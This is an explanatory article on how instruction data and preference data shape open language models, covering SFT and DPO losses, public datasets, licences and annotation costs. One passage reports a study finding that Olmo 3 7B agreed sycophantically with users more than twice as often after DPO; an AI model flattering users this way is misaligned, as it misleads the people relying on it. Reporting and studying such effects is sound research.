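# Instruction Data and Preference Data in the Post-Training of Open Language Models

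## How instruction data and preference data train a model

Developers turn a raw language model into a usable assistant mainly with two kinds of data, instruction data and preference data. Instruction data pairs prompts with answers for the model to reproduce. Preference data gives two or more answers to each prompt and a judgement of which is better. Developers who work in the open have millions of instruction examples but little preference data from human judges, while some prominent practitioners credit training on preferences with most of the improvement. How much the shortage matters depends on what each kind of data does to a model. Their effects are quite different in theory but hard to separate in practice.

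### From base model to assistant

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters to improve these predictions on a very large body of text, mostly from the web. The result is a base model, which continues text but has not been trained as an assistant.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses one prompt to show the difference between a base model and an assistant. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B answers George W. Bush, then continues with unrelated text about the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) made from Llama 3.1, gives Bush's name and dates in office, then stops.

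Post-training is all the training that takes a model from the first behaviour to the second. The usual order of its stages goes back to InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI trained GPT-3 on demonstrations, collected human comparisons between the model's outputs, trained a second model to predict those comparisons, and then used reinforcement learning to make the first model produce outputs that the second scored highly. The datasets were small by later standards, with roughly 10,000 demonstrations, 33,000 prompts with comparisons and 31,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning, according to Lambert.

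Ai2's recent models keep the stages in the same order but change what each one contains. *Tulu 3* (2024) starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on instruction data, then uses preference tuning, which covers any training on preference data, and ends with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. *Olmo 3* (2025) applies the same sequence twice, once for a reasoning model and once for an ordinary chat model.

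The standard open recipe of SFT, then preferences, then checkable tasks is a useful default, but some developers have departed from it. DeepSeek's R1 began with a small round of SFT, followed by a long reinforcement learning run on reasoning problems, a second round of SFT with about 800,000 examples, and a final mixed run that included preferences. Lambert reports that by 2026 several laboratories were training a set of specialist models and then transferring their skills into one final model.

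### One prompt, two kinds of example

Lambert's *Lecture 2* uses the example of a request to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. Instruction data pairs this prompt with one good answer, for instance that air molecules scatter the short blue wavelengths of sunlight more than the longer ones. Preference data adds a worse answer, about how light interacts with "the atmosphere and stuff", and a label that marks the first answer as chosen and the second as rejected.

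A preference label records only that one answer is better than another. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that a model can therefore learn from a well-labelled comparison even if every answer to the prompt is wrong.

The two formats also call for different work, since a person must be able to write a good answer for instruction data but only to recognise one for preference data. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) describes a trade-off between expert demonstrations, which are expensive but show the desired behaviour directly, and comparative judgements, which may be easier to get but give less direct supervision.

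### The SFT loss, and what it leaves out

A loss is a number that training tries to make smaller. For one instruction example the SFT loss is

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the given answer, $y_t$ is its token at position $t$, and $\pi$ is the probability that the model assigns. Training raises the probability of each token of the given answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it.

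Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the pretraining loss on different data, except that developers normally mask the prompt. Only the answer's tokens then count toward the loss, so the model learns to respond to questions instead of learning to write them. Developers also use a lower learning rate than in pretraining. For OLMo 2, Ai2 used a peak learning rate of 3×10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1×10⁻⁵ in SFT.

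SFT can teach a model format (answering a question, then stopping), style (length, tone, headings) and content. Training on worked solutions in mathematics or code, for example, makes the model more likely to produce the steps they contain. Researchers disagree about how much of this content is new to the model and how much it had already learned in pretraining.

SFT provides no way to mark an answer as bad. The formula takes only one answer per prompt. If a developer includes the vague sky answer in the data, SFT makes it more likely, and if the developer leaves it out, the loss contains no term for it. Because probabilities sum to one, raising the probability of one answer lowers the combined probability of the rest, but the loss does not determine which of them become less likely. A bad answer that shares most of its phrasing with the good one may well become more likely too. SFT also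 gives a mediocre example as much weight as an excellent one unless the developer removes it or reduces its weight by hand.

### Reward models and RLHF

A loss for preference data needs two answers in it. The standard choice starts from a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each answer gets a score $r$, and the probability that a judge prefers the chosen answer $y_c$ to the rejected answer $y_r$ depends on the difference between their scores:

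$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$, the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. A reward model is a model that learns such scores from preference data. Developers usually build it from the SFT model by adding an output layer that produces a single number, and train it on the ranking loss

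$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

If the reward model gives the chosen answer a 2 and the rejected one a 1, the predicted probability of the human's choice is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. With the scores swapped, the loss is 1.31. Adding 100 to both scores changes neither the probability nor the loss, so a reward score means little except in comparison with the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

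Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then puts the reward model to work. The language model generates answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

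The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for drifting from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on answers like those in its training data, and without the penalty the language model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

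Many people also use "RLHF" loosely for all preference tuning, including methods with no reinforcement learning in them.

### Direct preference optimization

RLHF is cumbersome because it requires training several models and sampling constantly during the run. Rafailov and colleagues showed that a developer can optimize the same objective with an ordinary loss on the preference pairs. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), needs no separate reward model.

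The derivation starts from the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In words, the best model takes the reference model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward, while $Z(x)$ rescales everything so that the probabilities sum to one. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer and far too expensive to estimate well. But the equation also runs backwards, and solving it for the reward gives

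$$r(x, y) = \beta \big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels. That leaves a loss made entirely of probabilities that the language model can compute:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \left[\log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

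The first log-ratio measures how much more likely the chosen answer has become since the start of this stage, and the second measures the same for the rejected answer. The margin is the first log-ratio minus the second. The coefficient $\beta$ scales the margin, and the sigmoid and the logarithm turn it into a loss that falls as the margin grows.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, the baseline setting in Raghavendra and colleagues' experiments, and partway through training the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected one. The model now gives the chosen answer about 7.4 times its original probability and the rejected answer about a twentieth of its original probability. The margin is 2 − (−3) = 5. Multiplying it by $\beta$ gives 0.5, whose sigmoid is about 0.62, so the loss is −log 0.62, or about 0.47. The loss was 0.69 when training began, because both log-ratios were zero.

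The next update raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The size of the change depends on a weight, which is larger the more wrong the model's current ordering is. Here the weight is about 0.38 (before multiplying by $\beta$), down from 0.5 at the start, so a pair that the model already orders correctly has a smaller effect on the update. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate.

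SFT on the chosen answer alone would capture much less of this. The table shows both losses in four situations, assuming for illustration that the reference model gave the chosen answer a log-probability of −40.

| Situation | Log-ratio, chosen | Log-ratio, rejected | Margin | DPO loss | SFT loss on the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 40 |
| The worked step | +2 | −3 | 5 | 0.47 | 38 |
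| Both answers became more likely | +2 | +3 | −1 | 0.74 | 38 |
| Both answers became less likely | −2 | −7 | 5 | 0.47 | 42 |

The SFT loss is 38 whether the bad answer's probability has fallen almost to zero or risen twentyfold. The DPO loss differs between these cases, but it depends only on the margin, so it is just as low in the last row, where both answers have become less likely. Lambert notes that both probabilities often fall in real training runs. The lost probability moves to other answers, possibly ones that nobody has compared with anything, and how much harm this does in practice is not well understood.

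The two losses differ enough that the same dataset can make a model worse under SFT and better under DPO. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, took a public preference set and kept only answers from models weaker than the ones they meant to train. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, SFT on the chosen answers cut the average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5. The 3B model went from 57.8 to 54.0 with SFT and to 59.0 with DPO. The DPO gains are small, but the scores moved in opposite directions because SFT trained the models to imitate weaker text, while DPO trained them on the contrast between the better and worse answers in each pair.

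In a toy version of the experiment, the 3B model started with about 5.9 bold section headings in a typical answer. SFT on answers with three headings lowered the count to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred an answer with three headings over one with two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word a heading of its own. Reversing the pairs lowered it to 1.1, and pairs with equal counts barely changed it. DPO moved the count past those in the training pairs because a preference pair gives the model a direction without a stopping point, whereas an SFT example gives it a target.

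That direction includes every consistent difference between the two answers, even those no one meant to teach. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7B version of Olmo 3 sycophantically agreed with users more than twice as often after the DPO stage as before it.

### Where the answers and the labels come from

Preference data is on-policy when the answers come from the model in training or a close relative, such as its own SFT checkpoint. Answers from other models are off-policy. The distinction matters because DPO shifts probability on the exact text in each pair. If the model would rarely write either answer, much of that shift affects text it was not going to produce anyway. Lambert explains that instruction data avoids this problem because developers apply it to a base model that cannot yet answer properly,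 and the SFT loss does not need contrasting answers. For *Tulu 3*, Ai2 compared its own SFT model's answers with those of other models. Whether good preference tuning requires on-policy data is disputed.

The labels can come from people or from models. Synthetic data is training data that a model produced, whether answers or judgements. Distillation is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Both the answers and the judgements in Tülu 3's preference data are synthetic. Several strong models wrote answers, GPT-4o scored them, and Ai2 paired the top answer with a lower-scoring one.

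The preferences in an open model's preference data often don't come from people. For 125,000 of Olmo 3's pairs, there was no judge. The chosen answer came from the 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 and the rejected one from the 0.6-billion version, on the assumption that the bigger model usually does better. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs. Programs can also supply labels, for example by pairing a correct answer to a mathematics problem with an incorrect one.

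Researchers also use human or machine judges to evaluate models. A win rate is how often a judge prefers a model's answer to a reference answer.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, and a program rewards it when its final answer is correct, so the method needs no judge or preference pairs. *Tulu 3* introduced the method under that name as a last stage after preference tuning.

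Outsiders can inspect only the parts of this process that the developer releases. An open-weight model comes with its parameters, so anyone can run it and train it further. A fully open model also comes with its training data and code. Olmo 3 is fully open, with data and checkpoints for each stage. Tülu 3 is a mixed case because Ai2 published its post-training data, recipes and code but built it on Llama 3.1, whose training data Meta has not released. An outsider who has only the weights can measure what the finished model does but cannot retrain it with the preference data left out.

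### Why the two kinds of data are hard to separate

Even when all the data is available, sorting it into instruction data and preference data is harder than the definitions suggest, mainly because rejection sampling turns preference judgements into instruction data. The developer has the current model generate several answers to each prompt (often 10 to 30 or more), scores them with a reward model, and trains the model on the best ones with the plain SFT loss.

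Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four answers to each. One method keeps the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, so if a prompt's answers score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the developer keeps only the first. Another method keeps the five highest-scoring answers out of all twenty. In the example, this selects two answers to one prompt, with scores of 0.9 and 0.7, and none to another, whose best answer scores 0.6. The second method can therefore skew the data towards easy prompts.

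A reward model trained on preference pairs can be used to select answers for an instruction dataset. The language model then learns to imitate the selected answers. Meta trained Llama 2 Chat partly in this way. Some of the preference information is lost because the dataset leaves out the rejected answers, so the language model isn't trained to avoid them.

A cruder method is to delete the rejected responses from a preference dataset and run SFT on the preferred ones. Rafailov and colleagues recommend this when DPO has no suitable SFT model to use as its reference, and Geng and colleagues did it to get their comparison.

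The preference stage also depends on the instruction data. The SFT model typically writes some or all of the answers that judges compare, serves as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the DPO loss, and is the usual starting point for the reward model, so the effects of the instruction data carry over into the preference stage. Some methods combine the two losses. ORPO, a relative of DPO, uses a single objective that contains both an SFT-like term favoring the chosen answer and a preference penalty.

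Distillation also makes it harder to separate the effects of instruction data and preference data. Lambert lists GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B among the models that wrote Tülu 3's instruction answers, and Meta had used DPO on its Llama 3 assistants. A developer who runs only SFT on answers like these is still training on the results of another developer's preference tuning. An experiment that removes the DPO stage from such a pipeline measures only what DPO adds to that indirect effect, which may be much less than the total contribution of preference data.

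## What data open developers can obtain, and at what cost

Open developers can download millions of preference pairs, but forum voters or language models judged most of them. A person compared two answers from an AI assistant in at most a few hundred thousand pairs, and many of those answers came from models that are now far out of date.

### Public instruction data

The early public instruction sets are small and differ mainly in who wrote the answers. An OpenAI model generated the 52,000 examples in Stanford's Alpaca (March 2023). ShareGPT holds about 90,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had chosen to share by April 2023. Volunteers wrote the roughly 161,000 messages in OpenAssistant (April 2023), which covers many languages. Hugging Face commissioned human writers for the roughly 10,000 examples of No Robots, buying the data the way the large laboratories do, as Lambert recounts in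 *Lecture 8*.

Alpaca and No Robots carry non-commercial licences. OpenAssistant has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lists ShareGPT under CC0, which waives nearly all rights. The paper also uses WildChat, a later collection of a million ChatGPT conversations that ends in April 2024 and is available under the open ODC-BY licence.

The sets that developers train on today are much larger, and models wrote most of the answers. *Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe et al., 2025) compares two of the largest. Ai2 built its mix of 0.94 million examples for Tülu 3 by filtering older sets, including WildChat and OpenAssistant, then having GPT-4o write prompts to fill gaps in mathematics, code, safety and instruction following. SmolTalk, which Hugging Face built for its small SmolLM2 models, has about 1.04 million examples and relies on Alibaba's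 Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct for several parts. Training the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on Tülu's mix raised its average over 14 benchmarks from 41.7 to 50.3, and training it on SmolTalk raised the average to 51.4. A selection from both sets, 14% smaller than Tülu's mix and 23% smaller than SmolTalk, matched or beat them on the main benchmarks, so a fair part of this public data is redundant.

The supply of data has kept growing. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that the 7B version of Olmo 3 used about 2.3 million SFT examples for Think, its reasoning model, and another 2.2 million for Instruct, its chat model. Rufus-Air's post-training used about nine million public examples.

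### Public preference data in 2023

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives the best snapshot of the early public preference data. It lists the public comparisons that Meta, which had decided not to rely on public data, used alongside its own.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Average tokens per example | Source of the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 122,387 | 251.5 | People comparing a chatbot's answers |
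| Anthropic Harmless | 43,966 | 152.5 | People comparing a chatbot's answers |
| OpenAI Summarize | 176,625 | 371.1 | People comparing summaries |
| OpenAI WebGPT | 13,333 | 237.2 | People comparing researched answers |
| StackExchange | 1,038,480 | 440.2 | Forum votes |
| Stanford SHP | 74,882 | 338.3 | Forum votes |
| Synthetic GPT-J | 33,139 | 123.3 | Synthetic data |
| Meta's own (private) | 1,418,091 | 798.5 | Paid annotators |

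The rows add up to 2,920,903, slightly more than the 2,919,326 that Meta printed as the total, so the rows are safer to quote.

The seven public sets contain about 1.5 million comparisons, roughly as many as Meta bought, but 74% of them come from forum votes. Only the two Anthropic sets, together known as HH and available under the MIT licence, contain conversations with a general assistant. They have 166,353 pairs in total, less than an eighth of the number Meta bought.

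Forum votes are an indirect kind of preference. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes how Stanford SHP gets its labels from 18 Reddit forums. If the later of two comments has the higher score, the dataset marks it as preferred, because it received more votes in less time. People wrote both comments, so the pair provides no direct evidence about the mistakes that models make. The forums' terms also apply to the data. Stack Exchange users publish under CC BY-SA, and SHP's makers collected its text under Reddit's API terms.

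Developers use different numbers of pairs from the same public set. The full SHP has about 385,000 pairs, of which Meta used about a fifth. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) lists 93,301 SHP pairs in RLHFlow, a popular mix of eight public sets, and 115,396 pairs from Anthropic Helpful, slightly fewer than Meta used.

### What developers have released since

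After 2023, most of the growth in open preference data came from replacing human judges with models. UltraFeedback, from October 2023, uses GPT-4 to score answers. Its 340,025 pairs make up 43% of the RLHFlow mix, and the four sets with human judgements, including Reddit votes, make up about a third.

| Dataset | Date | Size | Source of the judgement | Licence or terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | October 2023 | 340,025 pairs, as RLHFlow counts them | GPT-4 | OpenAI's terms can limit commercial use |
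| HelpSteer2-Preference | October 2024 | 9,125 | Paid annotators | CC-BY-4.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K | October 2024 | About 80,000 | People and models | Some commercial limits |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | March 2025 | 40,476 | Paid annotators, many of them specialists | CC-BY-4.0 |
| SynPref-40M | July 2025 | 40 million, 26 million after curation | Mostly models | No announced release of the pairs |
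| Arena Webdev Preferences | 2026 | 6,390 | Website users | Open release |

Nvidia's HelpSteer series is the main exception to the move towards machine judges. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Nvidia added pairwise judgements to a dataset that already had ratings. For its successor, which is more than four times as large, Wang and colleagues gathered answers from 17 models and had three to five people judge each pair on a scale from the first answer being much better to the second being much better. Over 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions took part. Those who judged science questions needed a relevant degree, and those who judged code needed work experience in software.

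Another source of human judgements is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors send a prompt to two hidden models and vote for the better answer. A test set for reward models contains 16,000 of these votes, and Arena has published larger batches, including one of roughly 140,000 in 2025. The newest release covers only votes on web pages built by models. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) introduced 6,858 of these votes and made 6,390 public. The researchers kept only votes from people who had used the pages for one to ten minutes, and dropped all ties. Arena votes show which answers real users prefer for their own questions, but the voters have no shared instructions and nobody checks their expertise.

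Many other recent human-labelled sets are meant for testing. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) used several as benchmarks, including LitBench, which takes its labels from upvotes on social media, and HREF, which uses majority votes among annotators. A developer who trains on such a set can no longer use it as a fair test.

The largest pool is SynPref-40M, from the company Skywork AI. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources on Hugging Face and kept 26 million after checking them. The first stage produced about a million pairs, some of which human annotators verified. Language models and a reward model then filtered the rest without further human work. The paper's list of contributions includes the release of eight reward models but not of the pairs. An outsider could collect much of the same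 raw material, but not the human corrections.

Liu and colleagues also found little new in the reward models that others had trained on public data. Of the 20 best on RewardBench, a standard test, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data, and they concluded that open preference data had stagnated since September 2024. HelpSteer3 has eased this a little. Still, *RightDiff* (2026) trained a newer reward model on pairs from a pool of about 109,000, which combined the 2024 Skywork set, HelpSteer3 and two other public sources, one of which pairs programs containing deliberately added bugs with their corrected versions.

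### Why the ratios mislead

Open developers now use far more instruction examples than preference pairs. Olmo 3 7B Instruct had about 2.2 million SFT examples and about 260,000 preference pairs, a ratio of roughly 8 to 1. For Llama 2, by contrast, Meta collected 27,540 written examples and 1,418,091 comparisons from its annotators, or about 1 to 51, because it had concluded that comparisons were a better use of their time.

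These ratios are not directly comparable, partly because they count different things. Meta's numbers count human work that it paid for, while Olmo 3's answers and preference pairs are mostly synthetic. The 8 to 1 ratio therefore reflects what Ai2 could generate and chose to use, and is weak evidence of how many human comparisons Ai2 would have wanted at a lower price.

The ratio of instruction data to preference data also depends on which data are counted. Ai2 began the SFT of Olmo 3 Instruct from the Think model's SFT checkpoint, which had been trained on 2.3 million examples, and then added 2.2 million more. Counting both sets gives about 17 instruction examples for each preference pair. Meta's 27,540 examples exclude the instruction data it later made by rejection sampling. Its reward models also trained on public comparisons, which are not included in the 1.4 million it bought.

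The length of examples also matters. Meta's collection has 11.6 times as many comparisons as Anthropic Helpful, and its conversations are longer, so it has roughly 35 times as many tokens, counting the conversation and both answers. For instruction data, a short factual answer and a long worked proof each count as one example, although the proof contributes many more tokens to the SFT loss.

The amount of judgement behind each pair also varies. UltraFeedback has four scored answers to each of about 64,000 prompts. A developer can make up to six pairs from four answers, or take only the best answer and one worse one, so the same judgements can yield very different numbers of pairs. By contrast, HelpSteer3's 40,476 entries draw on more than 120,000 individual human judgements. Some of those entries are ties, which Nvidia released but did not use to train its reward models.

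Quality can matter more than any of this. In an early version of Liu and colleagues' experiment, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve the reward model. Yet about 290,000 checked pairs, 1.8% of the 16 million then in the collection, were enough for an 8B reward model to beat the best earlier open one, which had 70 billion parameters. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used a separate reward model to check the preference data for Tülu 3, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and a fourth public set. Its choice matched the recorded one in only 70–80% of pairs. Some of the mismatches are surely the reward model's errors, since it was also trained on public preference data, but a large public set can contain many doubtful labels.

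### What human preferences cost

Price is the simplest reason for the shortage. *The state of post-training in 2025*, a post in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, puts the price of a human preference at roughly $5 to $20 and that of a model's judgement at less than a cent. At those prices, labelling Olmo 3 Instruct's 260,000 pairs would cost between $1.3 million and $5.2 million with humans and less than $2,600 with a model.

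The post also gives rough estimates of what Meta spent on post-training, based mainly on staff and data costs.

| Model | Lambert's estimate | What he thinks it covered |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (early 2023) | Far below $1 million | Instruction tuning only |
| Llama 2 (mid-2023) | $10–20 million | 1.4 million preference pairs, RLHF, instruction tuning, safety work |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | More than $50 million, perhaps much more | Similar preference data, larger models, a team of about 200 |

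These figures are an outsider's guesses, not numbers from Meta. The Llama 2 figure is consistent with the price range, since 1.4 million comparisons at $5 to $20 each would cost $7 million to $28 million. Lambert has inside knowledge of Tülu 3, which he helped develop, and estimates that it cost more than $1 million even though Ai2 bought no human data for it.

### Why the data stays private

Most laboratories buy human preference data from specialist vendors, and this data is hard to turn into a public dataset. In Lambert's account, a contract of about $500,000 counts as small. At the prices above, it would buy between 25,000 and 100,000 comparisons. The vendor delivers them in weekly batches over about six weeks. The buyer uses the first weeks to correct the instructions and may throw away much of the early data. It hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week.

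New or small buyers may struggle to obtain data from vendors, who have a limited number of qualified annotators and tend to favour large budgets and well-known names, though they often discount a first order. Vendors also schedule work in high-demand fields such as mathematics and code weeks ahead, so a laboratory whose model is late can't simply postpone the collection. Lambert reports that some vendors delivered what they had promised only after customers threatened legal or financial action. He thinks laboratories have probably spent millions of dollars on comparisons that were never used to train a final model.

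Default contract terms often forbid buyers to publish the data they buy. A buyer who wants to release the data must notice the clause and negotiate a change, perhaps from a weak position.

Preference data also quickly becomes less useful to the laboratory that bought it. Meta collected comparisons for Llama 2 every week, and as the chat model improved, its answers drifted away from those that the reward model had learned to score. Meta therefore gathered new comparisons from the latest version before each round of tuning. The full set of 1.4 million pairs contains judgements about successive versions of Llama 2. It might well help another developer train a general reward model, but it would not reproduce the benefit Meta got from fresh data each week. Human-written instruction data doesn't have to come from the model being trained, so it is easier to keep, combine and share.

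The instructions to annotators usually stay private as well. OpenAI published its instructions for InstructGPT in 2022 but later deleted them. Lambert recovered them and now hosts a copy. Annotator instructions determine part of what the model learns. For HelpSteer3, Nvidia asked people who judged code to check whether it had enough comments and followed an established style. Without those instructions, a researcher who found a preference for heavily commented code in the data could not tell whether programmers liked it or Nvidia had asked for it.

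The choice of vendor can also affect preference data. In HelpSteer3, Scale AI's annotators mostly expressed a clear preference, while Translated's annotators, who judged the multilingual part, more often rated the two answers as nearly equal. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two companies may train annotators differently, but the multilingual prompts may also have been easier, which would have made the answers closer in quality.

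### Is there any fully open human preference data?

Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has fully open human preference data released with the methods used to collect it. He names HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 as the largest recent human preference datasets. In his lecture, he makes the weaker claim that "very few" open models meet this standard, and says HelpSteer offers the best examples.

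Some human-annotated datasets are openly available and well documented. HelpSteer3 has a licence that permits commercial use. Nvidia named both vendors, published the annotation guidelines, listed where the annotators lived and explained its rules for removing outliers and strong disagreements. It did not publish the price or the judgements it filtered out, but another group could follow most of the procedure. OpenAssistant also published its data under a permissive licence, and its volunteers were not contracted through a vendor.

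The claim is more accurate for finished models. Nvidia trained its best HelpSteer3 reward models from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an assistant that Meta had already tuned with unreleased preference data. A language model trained with such a reward model indirectly learns some of those preferences. OpenAssistant fits Lambert's claim less well, since the project had also released a reward model by 2023. But a reward model is not an assistant, and Wang and colleagues rate OpenAssistant's data as poor by later standards because volunteers worked with few quality controls. The fairest version of the claim is that no leading open assistant comes with both all the human preference data used to train it and a full account of how that data was collected. Developers could still start from an existing open dataset of useful size.

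### Instruction data depends on stronger models

Instruction data is plentiful largely because models generate it, so open developers depend on the models' owners. Karouzos and colleagues report that Olmo 3's Think model was trained on outputs from two open-weight reasoning models, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. They report that Olmo 3's Instruct data draws on several sources, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.

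Taking training data from a few strong models can also make the trained model's answers more alike. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much they differed in meaning. After SFT, the Think model had lost 62% of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks, while the Instruct model had lost 38%. They link the difference to Think's narrower set of teachers. Instruct started from the Think model and its data also covered different tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the teachers. Still, it suggests that millions of examples from two models contain less variety than their number implies.

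OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its models' outputs to train competing models. A public licence on a dataset doesn't remove this restriction. ShareGPT, for example, is available under CC0, but ChatGPT wrote the answers in it. Wang and colleagues warn that OpenAI's terms can also limit commercial use of preference datasets labelled by GPT-4.

Nvidia took unusual care to avoid the problem in HelpSteer3. It used the users' messages from ShareGPT and WildChat conversations but replaced ChatGPT's earlier turns with text from models whose terms allowed commercial use. It also signed an agreement that let it publish answers from two Mistral models under a permissive licence. These steps took extra work, and the replaced turns occasionally made a conversation read unnaturally, although a check of about a hundred examples found few serious cases.

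Most open researchers seem to worry less about OpenAI's terms. Interconnects reported in early 2025 that this concern had faded and that training on strong models' outputs had become common practice. A university group can perhaps accept uncertainty about the terms, but a company that wants to sell a model has more reason to check where each answer in its training data came from.

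## The view that preference data produces most of the gains

The strongest claims for preference data come from researchers who had a lot of it. In 2022, OpenAI's researchers measured a large gain from human comparisons. A year later, Meta's Llama 2 team shifted its annotators' effort from writing answers to comparing them. Thomas Scialom, who led that work, later summarized his view as "100% to RLHF", and Lambert urged open developers to take the lesson seriously. The case is good, but parts of it support a narrower claim than Scialom's.

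### InstructGPT

About 40 contractors produced the human data for InstructGPT. They wrote answers to some 13,000 training prompts (slightly more than Lambert's round figure) and ranked the models' answers to 33,000. The preference data was larger than the prompt count suggests, because the contractors ranked four to nine answers per prompt. Each ranking gives between six and 36 pairs, so the 33,000 prompts yielded between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. Pairs from the same ranking overlap a lot, though, and when OpenAI shuffled them together as separate examples, the reward model overfitted after a single pass.

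OpenAI then asked contractors to compare models from each stage on prompts from customers whose data it had kept out of training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that plain GPT-3 did worst. A carefully written prompt with examples helped, SFT on the demonstrations helped more, and reinforcement learning on the comparisons improved the results further. The contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the SFT model of the same size 73.4% of the time. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-sized GPT-3.

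Using more instruction data did not match the gains from preference data. OpenAI also trained GPT-3 separately on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks rewritten as instructions. Both models did slightly worse than the one trained on 13,000 demonstrations, and InstructGPT beat the FLAN model in 78% of direct comparisons and the T0 model in 79%. But the public tasks did not match customers' use well. Classification and question answering, which those collections favour, made up about 18% of that use, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The result is therefore stronger evidence against poorly matched instruction data than against instruction data in general.

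The 73.4% figure is good evidence that a preference stage adds a lot to SFT, but weaker evidence that money is better spent on comparisons than on demonstrations. InstructGPT had all the SFT model's data plus the rankings, and its training took about 12 times as much compute (60 petaflop/s-days against 4.9). OpenAI did not test how well a model would do if the contractors had spent their ranking hours writing more demonstrations instead.

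The test also measured what people prefer, which is what the preference stage optimizes. Contractors who had produced no training data gave similar verdicts, so the model had not simply learned to please the same 40 people. However, reinforcement learning lowered scores on some public benchmarks for reading comprehension and translation, and OpenAI had to mix in pretraining updates to recover much of the loss. Its researchers also suggested that contractors might give a more efficient signal by editing the model's answers than by comparing them, an idea Meta later adopted.

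### Llama 2 stops writing and starts comparing

Meta began Llama 2's SFT with public instruction data but found it too uniform and too low in quality for dialogue. Results improved notably when the team replaced millions of those examples with far fewer from its own vendors. The team stopped after collecting 27,540 vendor examples.

The decision to stop collecting SFT examples rested partly on a small check. Touvron and colleagues compared the annotators' answers with the SFT model's by hand on 180 examples, and were surprised to find that the model's answers were "often competitive". Once the model writes about as well as the annotators, it gains little from more examples of the same kind. Meta moved its effort to preference comparisons and eventually collected 1,418,091 of them.

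A check of 180 examples can reveal a wide gap between people and a model, but not a narrow one, and the published finding doesn't include a rate. It also applies only to the annotators Meta had hired and the kinds of prompts they wrote. The check shows that instruction data from this source was becoming less useful, which is a sensible reason to stop buying it. Data from better writers, or worked solutions to harder problems, might still have improved the model a good deal.

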